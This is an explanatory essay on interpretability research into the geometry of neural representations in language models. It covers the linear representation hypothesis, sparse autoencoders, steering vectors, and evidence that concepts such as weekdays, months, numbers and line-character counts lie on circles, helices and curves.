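# Methods that respect the geometry of neural representations, and whether they make networks easier to control

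## What are neural representations, and why are they usually described by straight lines?

A neural representation is the set of numbers that an artificial neural network holds internally while it processes an input. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers stand for, and many also try to control what the network does by editing them while it runs. Most tools for both treat a concept, such as the sentiment of a review or the gender of a noun, as a straight direction in a high-dimensional space. Since 2024, researchers have found concepts that seem to lie on circles, curves and other shapes, and have built methods that model those shapes. Judging these methods requires knowing what the straight-line tools assume, and several different assumptions go by the same name.

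### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of *d* numbers, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put *d* at hundreds in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write each layer as two additions to the vector *x* at a given position:

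x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

The attention block brings in information from earlier in the text, and the feed-forward block works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each block only adds to the vector, so the vector at any layer is the original token vector plus the output of every block so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position, and it is a point in *d*-dimensional space. An intervention changes that point during a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output.

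The individual coordinates of the point mean little. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the coordinates would change but the network would behave the same. Anything meaningful in the residual stream therefore can't depend on the choice of coordinates. Directions meet this condition, but so do planes, circles and curves, so this argument alone does not favour straight lines.

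### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

The case for straight lines began with word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if one fixed offset stood for gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised the general claim as the linear representation hypothesis: each concept is a direction in activation space, and its strength is the length along that direction. If concept *i* has direction dᵢ and strength xᵢ, the activation is

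h = b + x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

where *b* is a constant offset. The strengths can depend on the text in as complicated a way as one likes. Only the step from strengths to activation is linear.

The reasons to expect networks to store concepts along directions are mostly about efficiency. Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept stored along a direction in a single step, whereas a curved code would generally take several layers to unpack. A direction learned in one context can also carry over to others. These are decent arguments that directions are efficient, but training may not always find the efficient option, and for some concepts a single direction may not be the most efficient code.

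A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to represent many more concepts than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to store five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were nearly always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

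Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a concept active at strength 1 leaks about 0.31 onto each neighbour's direction. The leak does little harm as long as neighbours are rarely active together, and a nonlinear step afterwards can filter some of it out. High-dimensional spaces can fit many more concepts with little interference, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The 2022 paper explicitly left open whether large models behave like the toy ones.

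### The standard tools

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average from a cloud of activations and finds the direction along which the cloud spreads most. It then finds the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Keeping only the first two or three directions gives a flat picture to plot. PCA ranks directions by spread, which need not match how much they affect the network's output.

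A linear probe reads a label from a network's activations. The analyst collects activations *h* with labels, such as "positive review" and "negative review", and fits a weight vector *w* and a constant *c* so that *w·h + c* is above zero for one label and below zero for the other. A successful probe shows that the information is linearly readable, but not that later layers use it. A failed probe may mean that the network has no linear code for the information, or that the analyst probed for the wrong concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second case, in which Nanda and colleagues probed a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes for whether each square was "black or white" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99%.

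A steering vector is an intervention, and the usual recipe is a difference of means. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from an interpretability company, uses truthfulness as its example. Average the activations from several true statements, average those from similar false ones, and subtract:

v = mean(true) − mean(false)

During a later forward pass, linear steering replaces the activation *h* with h + αv, where α sets the size of the push. Every activation moves along the same direction *v*, wherever it started. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that two well-known methods differ on whether to rescale *v* first, so the same α moves activations by a different amount in each.

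Probes and steering vectors need someone to name the concept beforehand. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get the whole list of concepts at once. It is a small separate model that learns a dictionary of directions dᵢ, usually many more than *d*, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. An encoder computes the strengths, x = ReLU(Wh + c), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A decoder adds up the directions, ĥ = b + Σ xᵢdᵢ. In the basic version, training minimises

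‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |xᵢ|

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the trade between the two. (The directions have a fixed length, since otherwise the model could shrink the strengths and lengthen the directions to dodge the penalty.) The penalty does more than tidy up. Many different dictionaries would rebuild the activations equally well, and the preference for few active directions is what selects among them.

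An SAE feature is a dictionary direction together with the strength of its activation. The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues found it in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and increasing its activation made the model write about the bridge. The SAE training objective builds in the linear representation hypothesis, so an SAE will return a list of directions whether or not the network stores its concepts as directions.

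### What "linear" can mean

Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The phrase does not mean the same thing in all of them.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 definition, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had combined two claims. The first is that concepts behave linearly, meaning that the contributions of different concepts add up, and scaling a contribution changes its intensity but not its meaning. The second is that each concept is one-dimensional, represented by a single direction. Olah thinks addition and scaling are what matter. In his view, most existing work can adapt if some concepts turn out to need several dimensions, but if contributions do not add, it is "back to the drawing board". *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues,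 2024) reported that weekdays are represented in a circle, which is evidence against the second claim but does not contradict addition.

A further sense of "linear" is that a linear map can read the concept back out, which does not quite follow from addition. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how many dimensions a network needs to store *m* concepts when at most *k* are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions suffice, an old result from compressed sensing. If the readout must be linear, they prove that the number has to grow almost as fast as k², and that k²·log m is enough. Either way, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition remains possible, but linear readout requires many more dimensions for each extra concept active at the same time.

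Their example of "cat" and "happy" also shows why a probe makes a poor steering vector. Suppose the overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy" are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A probe for "cat" that is unaffected by "happy" must be perpendicular to the "happy" direction, which gives (1, −0.75). This probe measures "cat" perfectly, but adding it to an activation raises "cat" by about 1.56 and lowers "happy" by about 0.94. The edit therefore makes the text more about cats but also less happy.

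Yao and colleagues give the general reason, which is that displacements and probes are different kinds of object, even though the computer stores both as lists of *d* numbers. If we re-describe the activation space with an invertible matrix *A*, which may stretch as well as rotate, a displacement *v* becomes *Av*, but a probe *w* must become *A*⁻ᵀ*w* (where *A*⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of *A*) to give the same readings as before. Converting a displacement into a probe, or the reverse, requires choosing how to measure length and angle. Researchers often convert between them without mentioning this choice.

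Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that a suitable choice of this kind can unite the reading and steering senses. Lee and colleagues object that the proof covers only a network's last layer, while probes and steering vectors tend to work best in the middle layers. They also distinguish a strong hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, from a weak one, that some are. Known counterexamples refute the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute, since its defender can always reply that the failed concept was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose tying each claim to one model, one location in it, one concept and one set of data, and stating whether the claim is that the concept can be read there or that the network uses it. This seems right, and it applies equally to claims about curves.

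### Curves, manifolds and geodesics

A manifold is a space that looks flat up close. A circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, but a short piece of it looks like a line, so it is a one-dimensional manifold. An intrinsic coordinate measures position along the manifold, such as the angle on a circle. A geodesic is a shortest path between two points along the manifold, such as the shorter arc between two points on a circle.

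Suppose a network placed the twelve months evenly around a circle of radius 1. The geodesic from January to June runs through February, March, April and May. The straight line between them cuts across the inside of the circle, and its midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre. The straight line from January to July passes through the centre, which is equally far from all twelve months. An activation there would be off-manifold, meaning unlike any that the network produces on natural inputs, and the network's training does not determine how it should respond to such an activation.

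Researchers use "manifold" loosely. They have a finite set of noisy activations, or a few centroids (such as the average activation for each month), and a smooth curve can be drawn through any twelve points. Calling the months a manifold implies that points on the curve between the centroids represent intermediate meanings. Olah suggests checking this directly, for example by testing whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. Researchers also apply the word to trees, which are not manifolds where they branch. Olah also warns that a clean ring in the first principal components does not mean the remaining components are noise, since the network may need them to keep nearby points apart.

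### What happens to the tools

Methods for finding such shapes are either supervised or unsupervised. In supervised methods, such as linear probes and difference-of-means vectors, the analyst names the concept and supplies the labels, so these methods can only find what somebody thought to look for. Unsupervised methods, such as PCA and SAEs, find structure without labels and can turn up things nobody expected. But each has an inductive bias, an assumption that makes it more likely to find some kinds of structure than others. An SAE's bias is towards sparse sums of directions.

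Each of the four tools has a different problem with the circle of months. PCA finds the plane containing the circle but not each month's angle on it. A linear probe for "is it April?" can work perfectly, because a straight cut can separate any one point on the circle from the other eleven, so a high score is no evidence that the months form a circle. An SAE may cover the circle with many directions, each tied to a small stretch of it. The problem is clearest for the steering vector. The vector that moves January exactly to July moves April to a point more than twice as far from the centre as any month, instead of to October. Goodfire describes a similar problem in a small model trained to predict frames of a simulated car on a hill, where straight-line edits to the car's position garbled the picture and edits along a fitted curve moved the car smoothly.

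None of this matters for concepts that a network represents as directions, and many seem to be represented that way, at least roughly. For other concepts, we need to know which of these tools give wrong results, how to detect the errors, and what to use instead.

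## What shows that some concepts need more than one direction?

The best-known case is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues defined what it would mean for a concept to need several directions at once, searched two language models for such concepts, and tested whether the models use the ones they found. They needed a definition because a two-dimensional picture on its own is weak evidence that a concept needs two directions. Plotting cities by latitude and longitude produces a map even if latitude and longitude are two separate one-dimensional concepts.

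### Irreducible features

Engels and colleagues use "feature" for any function that assigns a point in a low-dimensional space to each of some set of inputs, which is broader than an SAE feature. The points form a cloud. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the cloud lets us divide its coordinates into two groups, *a* and *b*, that meet either of two conditions:

- The cloud is separable, meaning that p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b). Knowing *a* then tells us nothing about *b*. Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
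- The cloud is a mixture, meaning that p(a, b) = w·p(a)·δ(b) + (1 − w)·q(a, b), where *w* is between 0 and 1 and δ(b) fixes *b* at zero. A share *w* of the points lies in a flat slice with fewer dimensions, and the rest, with distribution *q*, lie elsewhere. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own axis.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition.

Real clouds are noisy, so in practice two scores replace the yes-or-no test. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between *a* and *b* over all rotations, where mutual information measures in bits how much one coordinate tells us about the other. The ε-mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits inside a thin straight band:

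M = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε · RMS(v·f + c) )

Here *f* is a point in the cloud, RMS is the root mean square, and ε is 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

Suppose half the points in a cloud lie along the horizontal axis from −1 to 1 and half along the vertical axis, like a plus sign. A band along either axis contains about 52% of the points, so this is a mixture of two one-dimensional features that are never active together. If the points are spread evenly around a circle instead, the best band runs just inside one edge and contains only about 22% of them. The circle's coordinates are also dependent at every rotation, because knowing one narrows the other down to two values. The circle therefore appears irreducible by both tests. Both are needed because no thin band contains much of a filled square, yet the square is reducible,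 since its two coordinates are independent.

If the weekdays are seven sharp points at the corners of a heptagon, they are, strictly speaking, a mixture, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the cloud. Whether they count as irreducible is therefore a matter of degree, and depends partly on whether anything lies between the days.

The definition leads to a revised superposition hypothesis. In the original version, an activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by a single strength. In the new one it is

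h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

where each fᵢ is a short vector, the value of one irreducible feature, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in its own small subspace of the activation space. Only a few features are active at a time, and the subspaces are almost perpendicular to one another. Engels and colleagues prove that the number of such subspaces can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In their construction, though, the exponent shrinks with the square of the features' dimension. If that is close to the best possible, training should favour features with as few dimensions as possible.

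### Finding circles with sparse autoencoders

An SAE's dictionary is made up of single directions, but grouping similar directions should recover the plane of a circle. Two directions would be enough to span the plane, but almost every point on the circle would then need both, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE will tend instead to learn many directions around the circle, and neighbouring ones will be similar. Grouping them worked almost perfectly on artificial data with two circles in separate planes.

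The search has three steps:

1. Group the dictionary directions by cosine similarity. For layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this meant splitting about 25,000 directions into 1,000 clusters. For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, with 65,536 directions, the researchers linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, cut links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster, which gave about 2,700.
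2. Rebuild the activations from one cluster at a time, by running them through the SAE and setting every strength outside the cluster to zero. Skip any activation for which nothing in the cluster is active.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations and look at the planes formed by consecutive components, either by eye or by computing the two indices in each plane and averaging them.

The first step is the weakest, because *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) later found that similarity between SAE directions poorly predicts which directions share a manifold.

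In GPT-2, the search found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. In Mistral, it found the days and months again, with a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component tracks how strongly the whole cluster is active, which sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

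Among the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, the weekday, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index. This is decent support for the scores, though the researchers had already picked out these clusters by eye, and another reasonable way of combining the two indices ranked the month cluster 105th. They also inspected about 2,000 of the Mistral clusters and found no other clear examples. They suggest that most multi-dimensional features may have more than two dimensions, that the clustering may be too weak, or that there may not be many such features. The search shows that multi-dimensional features exist, but gives little idea of how common they are.

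### Editing the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them calendar arithmetic prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Seven days and seven durations make 49 weekday problems, and twelve months and twelve durations make 144 month problems.

| Model | Weekday problems correct (of 49) | Month problems correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
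| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 can't do the task even though it has the circles. The larger models' weekday scores are not great either. Mistral got all seven of the "seven days from" problems wrong, although the answer is always the day named in the question.

The edit applies to the token for the starting day. First, reduce the activations at that position to their top five principal components and fit a linear probe that maps day number *k* to the point c(k) = (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7) on a circle. Then replace the activation with

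h′ = h̄ + P⁺( c(k′) − P h̄ )

where h̄ is the average activation over all the prompts, *P* is the probe, P⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which converts a point in the plane back into an activation, and k′ is the new day. This puts the activation at the new day's position on the circle and sets everything outside the plane to its average. If the model relies on the plane, a prompt about two days from Monday should now get the answer for the new starting day.

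The experiment compared the circular edit with three baselines. The first replaced the whole activation with the activation from a prompt that contained the new day, which gives a rough upper bound. The second copied only the top five principal components, and the third used the average activation. In the early layers, the circular edit worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, and usually better than copying the five components. Its effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

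The measure of success is the difference between the logits of the original and new answers, where logits are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. For Mistral's weekday problems at layer 8, the original answer's logit ended up 2.58 below the new answer's on average, or odds of about 13 to 1 for the new answer. Using the plane found by the SAE search, instead of one fitted to these prompts, gave a gap of 2.01. The SAE plane also worked at layer 6, where it gave a gap of 2.32, while the probe fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect there.

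These large effects show that a plane is enough to change which day the model calculates from. The comparison with the five principal components is less impressive than it looks, because the circular edit also erases traces of the old day from the rest of the activation, while that baseline leaves them in place. None of the baselines was a one-dimensional edit, either. A further experiment gives better evidence that one dimension is too few. The researchers moved Mistral's layer-5 activation to a grid of points inside and outside the circle, out to twice its radius, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. Position along a single direction doesn't determine the angle, because points at many different angles share the same position.

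Mistral also seems to represent the answers in a circle. PCA on the activations at the last token of the prompt shows no obvious pattern, because they also encode the starting day and the duration. The researchers used linear regression to subtract everything in the layer-25 activations that depended on the starting day alone or the duration alone. The remainder lay on a clear circle, in order of the correct answer.

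### Is there anything between the days?

Engels and colleagues acknowledged that the weekday activations in their plots bunch at seven corners, with nothing in between. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The activations for "very early" shifted towards the previous day and those for "very late" towards the next, which suggested that Mistral represents time continuously. But their only evidence was a plot, and they did not test control phrases or edit the activations.

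Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test more carefully, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. With sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", they found shifts in the same directions. These shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

They then used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for Wednesday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by about a minute at most. They also pushed the activation by the same amount along a direction outside the weekday plane, taken from the difference between "late" and "early" phrases. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model represents the time of day along a direction almost at right angles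 to the circle.

The gaps do not seem to represent uncertainty about the day. With sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. Ordinary web text did not fill the gaps either. Different contexts shifted all seven days together, and after Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, the activations fell into seven clusters.

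They also measured how much a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28. The effect was smallest at the seven days and along seven lines running outwards through them, the "spokes" of the title. This result deserves less weight than the others because the researchers say that the scores for weekday names produce much of the pattern, and that it is unclear whether low sensitivity reliably marks natural activations.

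This evidence makes the weekdays look more like the pentagon in the toy models of superposition than like a dial. In that pentagon, a network packed five one-dimensional concepts into a plane because they rarely occurred together. Such an arrangement counts as a mixture, and so as reducible. But it would not explain why the days are in calendar order, and a list of seven separate directions would leave that order out. The evidence still supports the claim that the weekdays share a plane and that a model's answers depend on the angle within it, but the claim that every angle has a meaning does not hold up.

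### Other shapes

Weekdays take only seven values, so they may be unusually likely to look discrete. Other researchers have found shapes for concepts with many more values:

- Years: Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, looked again at the twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small. In three dimensions they form a bending curve, with the years in almost perfect order along it (a rank correlation above 0.99).
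- Colours: in OpenAI's text-embedding-large-3, Modell and colleagues found colour names on a loop in the order of the colour wheel. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found colours on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension (2026).
- Temperatures and ages: these also form smooth shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, in which nearby values have nearby activations, according to Bhalla and colleagues (2026).
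- The tree of life: Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) covers more than 2,400 species of bacteria in a model trained on DNA. Distance along the manifold tracks evolutionary distance, except for the most distant pairs.

Curvature matters more in some of these cases than in others. In Evo 2, Goodfire also found a flat ten-dimensional subspace in which distances correlate with evolutionary distances at 0.98, or about 0.9 for branches of the tree left out of the fitting. Representing the tree takes many directions, but most of its structure may not need a curve. Simple statistics of short DNA sequences also predict positions in that subspace well, so the model may be picking up each species' general "style" of DNA.

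Modell and colleagues suggest why a network might use several dimensions to represent a single number. If an activation stores a number *z* along one direction, a linear readout can recover *z* and little else. If it also stores *z*² and *z*³ along two other directions, the activations trace out a curve, and the next layer can compute any cubic function of *z* in a single linear step.

### Codes that depend on magnitude

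The shapes above are all compatible with Olah's weaker sense of "linear", in which contributions add up and scaling a contribution changes only its intensity. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a code that isn't linear even in this sense. The researchers trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to memorise up to nine random symbols and repeat them in order. GRUs are networks that read one token at a time and keep a single running vector.

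The smallest networks store a symbol along the same direction wherever it occurs, and use magnitude to record its position. In simplified form, the sequence a, b, c becomes

h = 1·a + 0.1·b + 0.01·c

The largest term dominates, so the network outputs *a* first. It then receives *a* back as input and removes that term, which leaves *b* as the largest. The researchers call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. Making *b* ten times larger would change its position in the sequence rather than its intensity.

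To test this, they learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position, then replaced one symbol with another by adding the difference between the two symbols' vectors, scaled for the position. In networks with 64 dimensions, this onion edit produced the intended sequence 87% of the time. Edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position never worked, and edits that assumed one for each pair of neighbouring symbols worked 1% of the time. In networks with 1,024 dimensions, both kinds of linear edit worked every time, and the onion edit worked 94% of the time.

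Limited space probably explains the difference. Giving every combination of symbol and position its own direction would mean fitting nearly 300 directions into 64 dimensions, while the onion code needs only 30. Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models may also be short of space because they store so many concepts, but they did not test any transformers. The code also only suits tasks that read a sequence back in a fixed order. The result refutes the claim that networks always use linear representations, but it is weak evidence about what language models do.

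## Do networks compute with these shapes, or are the shapes by-products?

A network can use the information in a circular representation without using its circular shape. When Engels and colleagues moved a weekday activation to a new angle, the model's answers changed to match, so the plane containing the circle clearly matters. But later layers may only distinguish seven points, which they could do with almost any arrangement of them. This matters for control because if later layers respond to position along a shape, edits along it should have predictable effects, even between known values. If the shape is a by-product of training, there is no particular reason to expect this.

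### Addition as rotation

Circles could be useful because they make some arithmetic easy. Put month number *k* at an angle of 30*k* degrees, so that adding months means rotating. To find the month four months after November, start with November at 330 degrees, which has coordinates (0.87, −0.5). Four months is a rotation of 120 degrees, with coordinates (−0.5, 0.87). The usual formulas for the sum of two angles give

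cos(330° + 120°) = 0.87 × (−0.5) − (−0.5) × 0.87 = 0

sin(330° + 120°) = (−0.5) × (−0.5) + 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, which is March. The angles add up to 450 degrees, which is the same position on the circle as 90 degrees, so the calculation wraps past December without a separate step.

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues proposed that one-layer transformers trained only on modular addition work this way. Zhong and colleagues named this method the Clock algorithm and also found small transformers that do modular addition by a different method, which they called Pizza.

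### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock algorithm in three general language models, mainly GPT-J, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They first split GPT-J's number activations into waves and found strong ones with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component also rose in a nearly straight line from 0 to 99. They therefore modelled the activation for a number *a* as

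helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where *C* is a matrix fitted by linear regression. A line plus one circle makes an ordinary helix, and this version has four circles sharing one line.

To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a different sum, a′ + b, and replaced the activation at the first number with the fitted value for *a*. They then measured how much the logit of the correct answer to a + b rose. They did the same with the real activation for *a*, with its first nine principal components, with the circles alone, and with a ninth-degree polynomial in *a*. The table gives the largest rise at any layer, for addition and for five other tasks, as a percentage of the largest rise from the real activation. (For a mod 2, even the real activation raised the logit by only about 1, so the percentages in that row mean little.)

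| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| x − a = 0, find x | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix recovers more of the effect than the nine principal components, even though those components capture as much of the spread as any nine directions can. This is good evidence that the helix captures what GPT-J uses to add. The helix does worse than the components on three of the other tasks, including the last one, which only requires repeating *a*. GPT-J's representation of numbers must therefore contain something besides the helix.

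In some layers of GPT-J, a helix for the sum fits the activations at the last token of the prompt better than 27 principal components do. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that attention copies the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token, feed-forward blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for *a* + *b*, and later blocks turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so they infer the rotation from that step's inputs and outputs. The helix for the sum also fit less well in Llama 3.1 8B.

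They also tested why a network would not just add along a line. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations, with an R² of 0.997 (where 1 is a perfect fit), and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80%. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that small errors change the answer, whereas on the circle with period 10 they are 36 degrees apart.

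### Counting characters in a line

The best evidence for rotation comes from predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width. A model must predict a break when the next word will not fit. It receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it must count characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

The average layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its spread. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe alone would have suggested a straight line. Deleting the curve's subspace had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one test sentence, replacing the average for one count with the average for another, within the six dimensions, changed whether the model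 broke the line.

These edits show that the model uses the count. To see whether it uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues examined how it compares the count with the line width, which also has a curve. Each attention head uses one matrix to turn the current activation into a query and another to turn earlier activations into keys, and it attends most to the positions whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head's matrices rotate the curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

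This head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads rotate the curves by different amounts, so the heads' combined output differs between the two cases.

A one-dimensional code could not do this. The matrices could only rescale the count and the width, so the dot product would be proportional to the count times the width, which keeps rising as the line fills instead of peaking near the end. The code would also need a very large range to keep 150 counts distinguishable. The curve solves both problems, and the evidence that the model uses it is unusually direct because it comes from the model's own weights.

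The final decision about whether the next word fits depends much less on curvature. Late layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word as curves that bend only moderately and lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates "fits" from "does not fit" fairly well.

### Months that pass through numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers calendar questions by adding ordinary numbers, then converting the total into a month. The model doesn't rotate the month circle, which would be a natural guess from the results above.

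They first searched for small subspaces holding the starting month, the offset and the answer, and swapped their contents between prompts. At the last token, they could edit the starting month and the offset separately until the feed-forward block in layer 18. After that block, they could edit the answer instead. If the model had rotated a month circle, the answer should have been on a circle at this point. But probes found no reliable circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

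Feucht and colleagues then copied activations between calendar questions and plain sums. Copying from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer February, the month for a total of 14. Copying from "six months after August" into a plain sum produced 14, or sometimes 114. Across all months, copying in this direction gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time and never gave a month. The totals 9 and 21 both correspond to September and would share a position on a circle with twelve positions, but they produced different numbers.

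The network does use circles to compute the ordinary sum, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. For example, the sum for four months after November is 11 + 4 = 15. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 11 steps make a full turn plus 36 degrees. Adding 4 more steps, or 144 degrees, gives 180 degrees, which represents a last digit of 5. The circle with period 2 shows that the sum is odd, and the one with period 20 distinguishes 15 from 5.

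Feucht and colleagues traced much of this to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that feed-forward block. These neurons fall into groups, each of which writes to the circle with one particular period. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86%. Many of the 28 read one number through one set of weights and the other number through a second set, then multiply the results. The angle formulas need products like these, so this multiplication may be part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate, although GPT-J's feed-forward blocks do not multiply in this way.

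Probes fitted to these circles on plain sums could also steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours. But the edit had to make the circles ten times their normal size, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

The model's mistakes support this account. For offsets of up to one year, it answered 82% of month questions correctly, and most of its errors came when the count passed December. Rotating a month circle would have handled these cases automatically. On longer offsets, such as twenty months after October, the model had often computed the right total and failed only at converting it to a month.

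So Llama 3.1 8B computes with circles that represent numbers rather than months. The month circle at the input probably acts as a label that later layers convert into a number, which would explain why Engels and colleagues could change the answers by editing the angle on the month circle. The result covers only one model and only questions that count forwards.

### Where the shapes come from

If the model does not rotate the month circle, we need another explanation for its shape. Modell and colleagues start from two assumptions about representations. The first is that each value of a concept has its own unit-length vector, which changes continuously with the value. The second is that the cosine similarity of nearby values depends only on the distance *d* between them, as some function g(d²) that falls as *d* grows. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine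 similarity, so for small steps

distance between vectors ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d

Lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths in the concept. This explains why a year-long cycle would become a loop with evenly spaced dates, but not why a network would satisfy the assumptions.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shapes from the training text. They begin with word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. These models approximately factorise a matrix with entries

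M = log( P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) )

where P(i, j) is how often words *i* and *j* occur together and P(i) is how often word *i* occurs. Suppose that for two months this depends only on the gap between them, so that January and March have the same entry as June and August. If we take a wave that rises and falls once a year and average it using weights that depend only on the gap, we get the same wave back, multiplied by a constant. Waves are therefore the matrix's natural components (its eigenvectors), and the word vectors inherit the strongest ones. In the cases that Karkada and colleagues solve, the slowest waves are the strongest. One cosine and one sine with a period of a year make a circle, and faster waves add ripples to it. Historical years do not repeat, so the same argument gives an open curve with ripples.

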